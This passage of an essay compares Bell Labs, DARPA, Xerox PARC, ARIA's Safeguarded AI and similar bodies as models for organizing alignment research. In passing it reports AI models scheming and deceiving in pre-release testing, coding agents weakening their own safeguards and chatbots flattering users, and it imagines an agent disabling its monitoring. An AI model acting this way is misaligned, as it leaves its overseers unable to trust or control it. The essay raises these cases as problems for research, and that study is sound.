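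Only a small minority of Bell Labs employees did the research that made it famous. Noll (2015), in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, puts the research area at 10 percent of the laboratory. Estimates of the share doing basic research run from 7 to 18 percent, depending on the year and the source. Shortly before the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s, the laboratory had 25,000 employees at twenty locations, according to American Heritage's *Bell Labs* (2025). A tenth of that is 2,500 people, about four times the 2025 tally of full-time technical AI safety researchers.

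Kelly kept the researchers in their own unit and had other people run their budgets and workshops, but he also wanted them in contact with the people who built and ran the network. In 1943 he outlined a plan for branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories, so that engineers could finish a design beside the people who would make it. Gilliam (2023), in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, adds that researchers could not refuse a colleague's request for help. Those requests often gave them ideas for new research.

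The network's faults sometimes led to new science. In the 1920s Harold Black was trying to remove the distortion that amplifiers added to telephone calls. On a ferry to work in 1927, he realized he could do this by subtracting a small part of the amplifier's output from its input. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* traces the formal theory of feedback control, now a major field of engineering, to the notes he made on a newspaper page.

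Newcomers to Bell Labs found their direction by talking to colleagues. When Pierce joined in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and left him alone, which he later called close to "cruel and unusual punishment." He learned from colleagues that they needed better tubes for amplifiers, and later that the military needed tubes for radar. He guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way. Funders who let young alignment researchers choose their own topics should probably also introduce them to people who need the results.

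### Choosing which problems to solve

James Fisk, who later ran Bell Labs, estimated that of every thousand scientific problems, about a hundred are interesting but only one or two will benefit both science and the company. In 1948 Kelly set up a systems engineering department under George Gilman, where specialists looked for those one or two. The department built on earlier planning work at AT&T and came to employ about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff. Most of its members came from research, development or telephone operations, and Kelly wanted people objective enough to judge other people's projects.

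Systems engineers kept track of which parts wore out, what repairs cost and where the network was short of capacity. Some of the best opportunities were dull, such as replacing the sheathing on telephone cables. Chemists at Bell Labs developed a plastic for this, and one executive often pointed out that it saved more than the laboratory's entire research budget for that decade. A researcher could easily have missed the problem, because the cost could be hidden in a maintenance budget.

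The planning of the mobile telephone network is an example of systems engineering at Bell Labs. In 1947, two Bell engineers suggested using many small antennas to cover a region divided into hexagonal cells, with neighboring cells on different frequencies, so that the same frequencies could serve many callers at once. In 1966, when regulators seemed likely to release more of the radio spectrum, systems engineers Richard Frenkiel and Philip Porter had to find out whether the idea could become a business.

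They covered their office walls with maps and traveled the country counting hills. They had to decide how large a cell should be, since every antenna cost money, and how to split a cell as customers multiplied. They also had to work out how to pass a call from one antenna to the next as the caller moved, which nobody had done. Joel Engel joined them about a year later. The three found approximate answers and checked that the service could pay before development engineers spent months driving vans full of recording equipment around to measure signals.

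Gilliam thinks people who try to copy Bell Labs tend to copy the freedom and leave out the systems engineers. He blames stories about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, riding a unicycle down the corridors. Most of these stories date from after Shannon became famous, and Shannon called his freedom there "something of a special favor." Gilliam recommends that a young laboratory hire one systems engineer for every ten basic researchers. His evidence comes largely from the recollections of Bell Labs managers, who had reason to think their system worked, but the cellular example supports his view.

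Alignment research could use people like Bell Labs' systems engineers, whose job was to understand both the research and the needs of those who would use it. Researchers outside AI companies often struggle to tell which work developers will find useful. But Bell Labs' engineers could compare projects by cost and quality of service, while alignment researchers have no common unit for comparing a study of flattery in today's chatbots with a study of deception in systems that don't exist yet. The chatbot study would probably be chosen because chatbot users are already complaining.

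Kelly's rule that the necessary research should be finished before development begins might help with this. Before Bell Labs agreed to build the Nike antiaircraft missile, a study found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one area of radar. The laboratory did not start the project until researchers had closed that gap. Kelly said he knew of large military projects that had mixed research with development to save time and had lost time instead. General Groves had also mixed them and succeeded, though at enormous cost. An AI company that followed Kelly's rule would not begin training a model until it had the methods it needed to check that model's behavior.

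Pierce admired Kelly's scheme but thought it depended on strong leadership. Under weaker managers, he warned, research could drift from the company's purpose, and the rest of the company could ignore it. Systems engineers could also lose touch with the research and the factories. Pierce wrote that even Kelly did not find these gaps easy to bridge.

### The transistor

The transistor, Bell Labs' most famous invention, grew out of weaknesses in the telephone network, which used vacuum tubes to amplify calls and mechanical relays to connect them. In *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*, Ian Ross recalls that Kelly expected the network's progress to be limited by the relays, which were slow, and the tubes, which wore out quickly and used a lot of power. According to *Potential factors in Bell Labs’ intellectual progress, Pt. 1*, about ten years before the invention Kelly told the physicist William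 Shockley that he wanted a solid-state replacement.

The most likely materials were semiconductors, such as silicon and germanium, whose ability to conduct electricity depends on traces of other elements. Physicists had worked out much of the theory in the 1930s, but experimenters had tested it mostly on materials that were hard to control. Radar changed this, because its receivers used silicon and germanium crystals to detect echoes. Bardeen (1956) recalled in *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor* that by 1946 laboratories could make fairly pure samples and control their electrical properties.

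Kelly set up a solid-state research program in 1945, led by Shockley and Stanley Morgan. Its semiconductor group included John Bardeen, a theorist, and Walter Brattain, an experimenter. The group wanted to explain semiconductors from atomic theory and hoped to make an amplifier.

Shockley had already proposed a semiconductor amplifier. A voltage on a metal plate close to a thin film of semiconductor would draw extra electrons into the film and make it conduct better, so a weak signal on the plate could control a strong current in the film. He calculated that this "field effect" would be large enough to use, but when several colleagues tried it, they found no effect.

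By March 1946 Bardeen had a possible explanation. Electrons drawn toward the surface might get trapped there and shield the material underneath. In a later lecture, which SMECC's *John Bardeen* reproduces, he recalled that a small concentration of traps would be enough. The group then spent more than a year studying surfaces.

Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, use the laboratory notebooks to reconstruct the remaining work, which took place within a month. On November 17, 1947, following a suggestion by the chemist Robert Gibney, Brattain found that a conducting liquid could neutralize the traps. Four days later, he and Bardeen had an amplifier that used a drop of liquid, but it could not handle rapidly changing signals.

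Brattain replaced the drop with a spot of gold, expecting a thin layer of oxide to keep the gold from touching the germanium, but something went wrong in the preparation and the two touched. On December 15 he and Bardeen found that a voltage on the gold still controlled the current at a nearby metal point, but only when its sign was the opposite of what they expected. Bardeen concluded that the gold was feeding "holes" into the germanium. Holes are gaps left by missing electrons, and they behave like positive charges. He suggested putting two contacts extremely close together.

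Brattain wrapped gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil along the edge and pressed it onto the germanium. The device amplified in its first test on December 16. A week later, executives listened to amplified speech through headphones.

Bardeen said that nobody had anticipated the principle of the transistor when the program began. Bray (1997), in *Why Was the Transistor Invented at Bell Laboratories and Not at Purdue*, calls the discovery serendipitous because it came from trying to overcome the failure of Shockley's design. Bray had been a graduate student in the Purdue University group that developed much of the best wartime germanium. Early in 1947 he measured a resistance near a metal contact that was far lower than theory predicted. Holes were lowering the resistance, but nobody at Purdue could explain the result.

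Bell Labs kept the transistor secret for six months while it prepared patents. In January 1948 Seymour Benzer, a member of the Purdue group, remarked to Brattain that someone should put a second contact close to the first and see what happened. Brattain agreed that it would be a very good experiment and walked away.

Physicists at Purdue and Bell Labs were both trying to understand germanium, but Bardeen and Brattain's group at Bell also wanted an amplifier and recognized one when they saw it. This is good evidence for mission-driven research, which is organized around a result somebody needs, though it is only one case and Bell Labs also had more experts to consult. In his Nobel lecture, *Transistor technology evokes new physics*, Shockley (1956) similarly denied that a practical goal must degrade the quality of research.

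The bomb scientists had known in outline how their weapon would work, but Kelly's physicists had the wrong device in mind for two years. In that respect, the transistor work was more like alignment research than the bomb project was. Still, the physicists had a sound theory of the material, and they could test an amplifier by measuring whether it made a signal stronger. An alignment team that waited as long for a lucky result might not recognize it.

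The first transistor was hard to make, and its behavior varied from one unit to the next. In January 1948 Shockley conceived a sturdier design, the junction transistor, which sandwiches one type of semiconductor between two layers of another. His colleagues first built a satisfactory one in April 1950. Western Electric used the original type in telephone equipment from 1952, but the same year General Electric announced the first transistor that factories could readily make in quantity, and in 1954 Texas Instruments made the first from silicon. Humidity ruined early transistors so often that manufacturers had to seal them in airtight packages. According to Ross, it took almost 20 years to fully solve the reliability problem.

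Kelly managed the program well but not its people. He had warnings of Bardeen's frustration with Shockley and never stepped in (PBS, 1999). Bardeen left for the University of Illinois in 1951 and later won a second Nobel Prize there.

### The Picturephone

Bell Labs chose a bad project in the Picturephone, a telephone with a small television screen, despite good research and careful engineering. AT&T showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month. Very few customers signed up, and the company soon abandoned it. The Wall Street Journal calls it too expensive and clunky for its day.

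A Picturephone was also nearly useless to someone whose friends and colleagues didn't have one. Bell's engineers knew a great deal about cables and repairs because AT&T owned the cables and paid for the repairs, but they had no comparable records of whether people wanted to be seen on the telephone.

Alignment teams at AI companies face a version of this problem. They can count how often a model fails a test, but it is much harder to find out whether people are better off after months of taking the model's advice.

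### AI companies as industrial laboratories

Today's AI companies resemble Bell Labs in some obvious ways. They are private firms that employ many of the leading researchers in their field and build the products that use those researchers' discoveries. Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution* reproduces an interview in which Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, credits Google's laboratories with about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. AT&T could have made a similar claim about electronics. Hassabis has a stake in the 90 percent figure and nobody can check it, but Google researchers did invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017.

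OpenAI and others built businesses on the transformer, much as Texas Instruments did with the transistor. Researchers also move between companies. In June 2026, after several senior AI people had left Google, Demis Hassabis said at a public event that the company still had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any AI laboratory, according to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026).

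An alignment team inside such a company has three things that outsiders struggle to get. Some of its problems come from products in use, as when ChatGPT began to flatter people in 2025 or when OpenAI's coding agents weakened their own safeguards. It has more computing power than most universities can afford. It can also study AI models months before the public sees them.

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows why early access matters. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic's staff traced part of the model's bad behavior to a training dataset they had accidentally left out, which they then restored. Outsiders could find the problem, but finding this cause required knowing how Anthropic had trained the model.

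Working close to the product also makes it easier to get a finding used. Kelly had to persuade AT&T's managers to adopt new equipment, and he was good at it. An alignment researcher whose colleagues are training the next model can ask them to try a new method that week, while a university group with the same idea has to publish it and hope a developer tries it.

A company's interests affect which problems its researchers work on. AT&T paid for every broken cable, so its engineers usually wanted to fix the same problems its customers wanted fixed. An AI company loses customers when its agents delete files, so it will work hard to prevent that. It has less commercial reason to study faults that customers enjoy, such as flattery, or faults that might appear only in systems it hasn't built.

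Release dates create another difficulty. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months previously. That month OpenAI also revised its safety framework, reserving the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Kelly ran his laboratory for a telephone monopoly, so no competitor's launch could cut short a field test.

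Bell Labs tied its research more closely to products after AT&T lost its monopoly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, from the early 1990s about half of its researchers worked on joint projects with business units that had agreed milestones and timetables. Kelly had not put research on a schedule because he thought discoveries could not be scheduled.

### What a safety team depends on

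Kelly twice handed his resignation to the president of AT&T because he thought important work was underfunded, and both times he got the money. Safety researchers at AI companies have had less success with the same tactic. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team on aligning superintelligent systems, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

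Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had quit publicly within about a week that February, warning about the risks. Researchers who resign this way can inform the public, but they lose access to unreleased models, and their old employer loses a critic.

OpenAI changed its safety organization several times in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised a $555,000 job for a new head of preparedness, who would lead the company's assessments of whether its AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) added that one executive would now run both the research and safety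 teams.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of the restructuring. OpenAI disputed the story and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, since a company can keep a team's name while moving its people or its authority.

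The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment grew quickly during the months of these changes, partly because staff moved over from other work. A company can employ more safety researchers while giving them less independence.

Kelly's scheme suggests treating the two kinds of safety work differently. Researchers who develop alignment methods benefit from sitting beside the people who train the models, so merging them with research may help. Those who judge whether a model is safe to release are more like systems engineers, whom Kelly eventually put under their own vice president. If one executive is responsible for both a model's progress and the verdict on its safety, a bad verdict causes problems for that executive in both roles.

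Testers may also need defenders outside their organization. In 1953 Secretary of Commerce Sinclair Weeks tried to dismiss Allen Astin, director of the National Bureau of Standards, after the bureau's tests showed that a commercial battery additive didn't work. Kelly, who sat on the bureau's advisory committee, and Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, met with Weeks to defend the bureau's integrity, and Weeks reappointed Astin. The committee had legal standing, and neither man worked for Weeks. An AI company's safety testers usually have no comparable outside defenders.

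*Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) proposes shifting some of the control over money by creating about ten new laboratories, called "Bell Labs X," each inside a company. A government agency or philanthropy would pay $100 million of each laboratory's $120 million annual budget, and the host company would pay the rest. After about ten years, reviewers would judge the laboratories on their contributions to public knowledge, ignoring their commercial value to the hosts, and close the weakest two or three.

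Tsao is not writing about alignment, but an alignment laboratory of this kind could study real products without relying on the host for most of its budget. The host would still control the researchers' access to unreleased models, so the funder would have to write that access into the contract.

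## DARPA and Xerox PARC

Mervin Kelly's researchers worked for the company that would use their inventions. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) has no laboratories. It hires people for a few years, gives them money to fund other people's research and lets them stop whatever isn't working. In the 1960s its computing office paid for much of the early work on interactive computing, in which a person types at a machine and gets an answer at once. When the copier company Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970, it recruited heavily from the people that office had funded. Robert Taylor ran the ARPA office in the late 1960s and then helped to run PARC's computer science laboratory.

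### The program manager

The Eisenhower administration set up ARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Today the agency spends about $4 billion a year through roughly a hundred program managers. Most come from universities, companies or the military and stay for three to five years. A manager with an idea has to persuade the director that it is worth a program, then writes a public call for proposals, picks the teams, visits them and checks their progress against milestones. The manager can move money away from teams that fall behind and can ignore the advice of outside reviewers. ARPA leaves most such choices to the program manager, whereas in OSRD a committee voted on each project every week.

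The terms are short because a manager who will be gone in four years has little reason to protect a failing project. But a program can lose its champion halfway through.

DARPA managers proposing a new program still have to answer a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How is it done today? Who will care if you succeed? What are the midterm and final exams to check for success? Most alignment researchers could answer the first three, but the exams are much harder to set because researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution.

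### Licklider's office

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who came to ARPA in October 1962 to start its computing office, never had to answer Heilmeier's questions. Two years earlier, in "Man-Computer Symbiosis," he had predicted that people and computers would work on problems together, each doing what it did best. At the time, most computer users handed punched cards to an operator and came back hours later for the result.

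Licklider paid for time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among many users so fast that each seems to have it to themselves. He gave MIT about $2 million for a time-sharing project and supported groups at Berkeley, Stanford and elsewhere. He also backed Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute, who invented the mouse. Licklider chose people he thought were good and told them broadly what he wanted. In 1963 he sent them a memo addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network," asking how they might share programs among machines that could not communicate with one another.

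ARPA's most admired office, which Licklider led, began with a vision but no final test of whether it had succeeded. This is encouraging for alignment research, which can't define such a test either. But Licklider's researchers used what they built, and a programmer could tell within an afternoon whether a time-sharing system was better than punched cards. Alignment researchers also use AI models all day, but a user might never notice the failures that worry them most.

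Taylor took over the office in 1966. He had three terminals, connected to separate computers in Santa Monica, Berkeley and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each had its own commands, and he had to change chairs to reach another group. By his account, he proposed a network to ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, and left twenty minutes later with a million dollars from another program's budget. He wanted Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build it. Roberts refused, so Taylor asked Herzfeld to remind the laboratory's director that ARPA supplied more than half the laboratory's money, and Roberts soon changed his mind.

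Several universities did not want strangers using up their computers' time. Wesley Clark, a computer designer, suggested giving each site a small separate machine to handle the network traffic, which partly answered their objection. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Cambridge firm, won the contract for these machines and delivered the first in about nine months. On October 29, 1969, a student at UCLA tried to log in to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute. The system crashed after two letters, but he got through about an hour later. The network, called the ARPANET, later grew into the internet.

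Taylor and Roberts could overcome the universities' reluctance because ARPA had paid for many of their computers. No funder of alignment research has similar leverage over its field. An ARPA-style alignment program would have to ask AI companies for access to computers and AI models that the companies had paid for.

After 1969 the office had to promise more specific results, partly because Congress had barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year speech recognition program whose goal was a system that could understand connected sentences drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with an error rate below 10 percent. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the goal in 1976, partly by accepting only sentences that fit a restricted grammar, so it was still far from following ordinary conversation. DARPA did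 not fund the next stage that the researchers had expected. The program had produced useful results, including a search method that later speech systems kept, but because the goal was so precise, the researchers could also see which parts of the problem they could leave out.

### PARC and the Alto

According to Management Innovation eXchange, PARC's original charter was to create "the office of the future." Taylor did no computer research himself, but he knew who the good researchers were because he had funded them for years. He brought in Butler Lampson and Charles Thacker, who had done ARPA-funded work at Berkeley. Alan Kay came from ARPA's graphics group at the University of Utah. The laboratory held a weekly meeting called Dealer, where one person presented an idea and the others tried to find its flaws.

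Thacker and Lampson designed the Alto, which first ran in 1973, to be used by one person at a time. It had a mouse and a screen that could show a page as it would look on paper. Each Alto cost more than $10,000 to build, which was hard to justify for one person's typing. But PARC's researchers expected hardware to keep getting cheaper, and they wanted to learn what people would do with such a machine once everyone could afford one. Xerox eventually built well over a thousand, and PARC's staff used them every day.

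Alignment researchers inside an AI company get a little of this when they test models months before release. But they can't buy a model that is ten years ahead, and a model that needs much more computing power than today's may be dangerous to run in a way the Alto wasn't.

PARC's other famous inventions came out of the same effort. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs devised Ethernet in 1973 to connect the Altos to one another and to a fast printer, borrowing ideas from an ARPA-funded radio network in Hawaii. Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer, had started developing the laser printer at an older Xerox laboratory in Webster, New York, where his managers discouraged it. He moved to PARC in 1971 and had a working machine within the year.

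Taylor resigned in 1983 after a dispute with PARC's director, and many of his best people followed him to a new laboratory at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. A company that hires a research community through one trusted manager can lose that community when the manager leaves.

### Did Xerox waste PARC?

The popular story is that Xerox invented the personal computer and let other companies get rich from it. Steve Jobs visited PARC in December 1979, in a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares before Apple went public, and the Macintosh used many of the ideas he saw there. Xerox released its own office computer, the Star, in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation, and customers also needed the network and printer to get much out of it. IBM released its personal computer the same year, starting under $1,600. Xerox sold about 25,000 Stars. *Fumbling the Future*, a 1988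 book by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, covers this history.

The laser printer is the main evidence against the story that Xerox failed to profit from PARC. In 1977 Xerox began selling the 9700, a huge laser printer that printed two pages a second. Michael Hiltzik argues in his history of PARC, *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), that laser printing alone repaid Xerox's investment in the center many times over. His argument leaves out what Xerox might have earned from personal computers, a sum nobody can know.

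Xerox exploited the printer but not the Alto, which *strategy+business* blames on a top management "preoccupied with defending its core copier business" from Japanese competitors. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) offers a deeper explanation, which starts with Xerox's first great success, the 914 copier. In 1959 the 914 was too expensive for most offices to buy, and established firms had turned the technology down. Xerox leased it instead, for $95 a month with 2,000 free copies and a small charge for each copy after that. Customers made far more copies than expected, and for years Xerox made money whenever somebody printed a page.

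Xerox then judged PARC's inventions by the same standard. Laser printers produce pages, so Xerox's managers could see how they would make money. It was much harder to see how Ethernet or software would add to copying revenue. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom write that a successful way of making money "constrains the subsequent search" for others. Competent, well-informed managers can therefore turn down good ideas.

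Some inventors left to sell their ideas themselves, and 35 technology organizations came out of Xerox's research centers between 1979 and 1998. Metcalfe founded 3Com, which sold Ethernet for other manufacturers' computers. John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe in 1982, after Xerox declined to publish their language for describing pages to printers. They first thought of selling complete printing systems but instead licensed the software to printer manufacturers, starting with Apple. According to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, the successful spin-offs changed their business models until they were very different from Xerox's, while the failed ones did little to search for a new model.

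Some of Xerox's spin-offs became very valuable, but they did so by experimenting in ways Xerox probably wouldn't have allowed, which weakens the claim that Xerox wasted a fortune it could have kept. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough describes how a new technology's need for room to experiment and adapt can clash with the arrangements a parent company uses to coordinate with its spin-offs. Xerox made PARC a subsidiary with its own profits and losses in 2002, and gave it to SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, in 2023.

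### Safety research that nobody ordered

A Bell Labs engineer could expect the telephone company to want a longer-lasting cable. PARC's researchers often had no such customer inside Xerox, and alignment teams at AI companies are sometimes in the same position.

For AI companies, the equivalent of Xerox's laser printer was RLHF, which made AI models better products, so the product side needed no persuading. Other safety results could be much harder to get adopted. Suppose a safety team finds that an agent's attempts to disable its monitoring become much more common after several hours of unsupervised work, and recommends a break for human review every two hours. If the company sells its agents on how long they can work alone, the breaks would make the product worse. Even careful managers might reject the recommendation because they judge it by the measures they use for everything else, as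 Xerox's managers did.

PARC's researchers could leave and sell what they had invented, an option safety researchers mostly lack. Metcalfe, for example, could take Ethernet to customers who wanted it. A safety method usually works only inside an AI model that someone else owns, so a researcher who leaves with one would have to sell it to their old employer or a rival.

In 2021, several former OpenAI staff who had disagreed with the company about its direction and about safety founded Anthropic. Unlike PARC's successful spin-offs, which moved away from Xerox's business model, Anthropic sells access to AI models much as OpenAI does. Leaving gave its founders control over which safety research their company adopts, but they also took on the commercial pressures they had worked under at OpenAI.

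### Where the ARPA method works

Safety research that companies won't adopt on their own is a natural candidate for public money, and ARPA's way of spending it has many imitators. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two essential features of the ARPA model. The agency is free of the usual administrative rules, and its program directors have real authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them. The paper argues that the model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies, in fields where good ideas are failing to get money or reach users. Early-stage technologies are those at the bottom of the "S-curve," the usual path in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off.

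Alignment seems to meet all of these conditions, except perhaps that people disagree about what the mission is. But the technologies usually used to illustrate an S-curve, such as batteries or solar cells, have a measurable quantity on the vertical axis, so a manager can see that one battery stores more energy than another. If nobody can agree on what to measure for alignment, a manager with the authority that Azoulay and colleagues consider essential would be acting on a personal hunch.

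Letting a manager choose projects may be less reckless than it sounds. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, two of Azoulay's co-authors, studied proposal records from ARPA-E, an energy agency that has copied ARPA's method since 2009. They found that its program directors tended to favor proposals on which the expert reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Ordinary grant panels average the scores, so they tend to reject such proposals. In a field split between engineers and theorists, nearly every ambitious proposal will divide the reviewers, so a manager who can act on one reviewer's enthusiasm has an advantage over a panel.

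The evidence on results is more mixed. Goldstein and colleagues followed 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010. These companies patented at about twice the rate of comparable clean-energy start-ups, but they had no clear advantage over rejected applicants in raising venture capital or staying in business. The sample is small, and the program directors may have chosen companies that would have patented heavily anyway. Still, the results suggest that the method is better at producing inventions than at getting them used. The original ARPA had help with getting them used, because the military could buy what its contractors made.

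### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain has tried ARPA's method on a problem close to alignment. In 2023 the government set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modeled largely on ARPA. One of its first program directors, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, published a plan for a program called Safeguarded AI in early 2024. ARIA has backed the program with £59 million.

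Dalrymple's goal was to have a "gatekeeper" program check an AI system's actions before they are carried out. If an AI system proposed a way to balance the electricity grid, for example, the gatekeeper would require a mathematical proof that, given a formal description of the grid, the action keeps the chance of a harmful outcome below an agreed limit. The AI system could write the proof itself, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one and a small trusted program can do it. The plan avoids the dispute over whether an AI system is aligned, since the gatekeeper would stop a badly aligned one too. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, that the original hope was for working demonstrations to persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

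The program had three parts. Mathematicians would build tools for writing and checking the proofs, a new nonprofit team would get £18 million to train AI systems to use those tools, and other teams would apply the results to real problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18 million.

No team won it. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that each new leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop. Close to the application deadline, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple admitted he had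 not thought of that, and the chief executive approved the idea in one call.

ARIA next dropped a planned second round on physical systems such as energy grids and turned the applications toward cybersecurity. It moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, explains that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." Companies were already selling very capable systems to the public without gatekeepers. Ammann adds that international agreement on using such systems had become less likely. Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has stayed on as an adviser.

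The ARPA method worked well here in one respect. A manager who had spent years on an idea canceled a central part of it within days of deciding it was no longer worth the money, which few grant committees would have done. The cancellation also exposes a weakness. ARPA's computing office had a few years to work before anyone else cared about its subject, whereas companies may make a three-year AI program's assumptions obsolete before it has chosen its contractors.

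The new goal is easier to measure. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams work in eight-week cycles, spending the first six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent "red team" then spends a week trying to break in, which provides the kind of clear test Heilmeier asked for. In the last week, everyone studies the results and picks a harder target.

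DARPA's HACMS program, which Kathleen Fisher managed before she became ARIA's chief executive, is a precedent for this too. It used formal proofs to protect the control software of vehicles, including a helicopter, and the software withstood determined attackers. The difficulty was the labor, since verifying one operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work, and cites a 2025 benchmark on which standard AI models wrote verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language but only 27 percent in another. However, the benchmark gave the models the specification, a formal statement of what each program should do, so they had to write only the program and its proof.

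Writing the specification is the part of the program that most resembles alignment. ARIA warns that a proof removes bugs only relative to a specification, which may itself be incomplete. Experts can probably write down most of what they want from a firewall, but nobody can do the same for "be helpful." Ammann lists two related open problems. One is how people should agree on acceptable levels of risk. The other is whether the program can assume that leading AI models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030," because the AI agents that write the proofs have to be reliable enough to be useful. The program therefore now depends on other people's progress on alignment, although it began partly as a way around the problem.

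By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones, and in November it was still inviting more teams to apply. Some of the early theory projects have closed, among them one on "learning-theoretic AI safety," which took on alignment more directly than most, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The program ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge what it will produce. Containing AI agents would help alignment researchers even if alignment remained unsolved. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the open-source tools to train their next AI models, since a proof has to cover every case and is much harder to cheat than tests. If he is right, the companies will adopt the tools mainly because they make better products, as Xerox did with the laser printer.

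### X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has started an experiment that relaxes one of ARPA's rules, a $1.5 billion initiative called X-Labs that will fund new independent research organizations. Adam Russell, who runs it, previously worked at DARPA and two of its imitators and helped set up the US government's center for AI standards. He said in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), an interview for the newsletter Statecraft, that he wanted to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects."

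Each chosen team first gets about nine months and, according to R&D World, up to $1.5 million to plan its organization and show some technical progress. Russell borrows a DARPA phrase for what he wants by then: "Take us from disbelief to doubt." After that, NSF promises full-time staff, operational independence, and milestone-based funding.

Russell's reasons fit alignment rather well. He argues that optimizing a funding system assumes you know exactly what you want to build, and that when the future is this uncertain, it is better to try many kinds of organization. An alignment team could use nine paid months to work out which problem it was solving, which ordinary ARPA program managers are expected to have done already. But later funding still depends on milestones, so the team would only postpone answering Heilmeier's last question.

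NSF has announced five topics: scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function," and the physical limits of computation. None of them is alignment or AI safety. NSF says it chose areas where American competitiveness is a priority. In September 2026 it asked the public to suggest more topics.

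## The Institute for Advanced Study

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, gives its professors permanent posts and lets them choose their own subjects. They have no students to teach, and the Institute has never asked them for milestones. Albert Einstein worked there from 1933 until he died in 1955. The precedent appeals to alignment researchers who think their field lacks a theory, because nobody can schedule the discovery of a new theory. But the Institute's most influential product was a computer that engineers built there, mostly with military money, over the objections of some professors.

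### Flexner's argument for useless knowledge

Abraham Flexner, the Institute's founding director, had become known for his scathing 1910 survey of American and Canadian medical schools. *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939) recounts his conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who planned to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. Flexner asked him who was the most useful worker in science, and Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last step. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations for electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in the 1880s. Neither had cared whether his work was useful.

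Nobody in Maxwell's day could have known that his equations would lead to radio, so a donor who insists on usefulness might turn away the next Maxwell. Flexner conceded that his policy would also free some "harmless cranks" and waste some money, but he thought it worthwhile. His evidence has an obvious gap. He started from successful inventions and traced them back, and he didn't count the curious physicists whose work led nowhere or the discoveries made by people with a specific goal, such as the Bell Labs physicists who wanted an amplifier.

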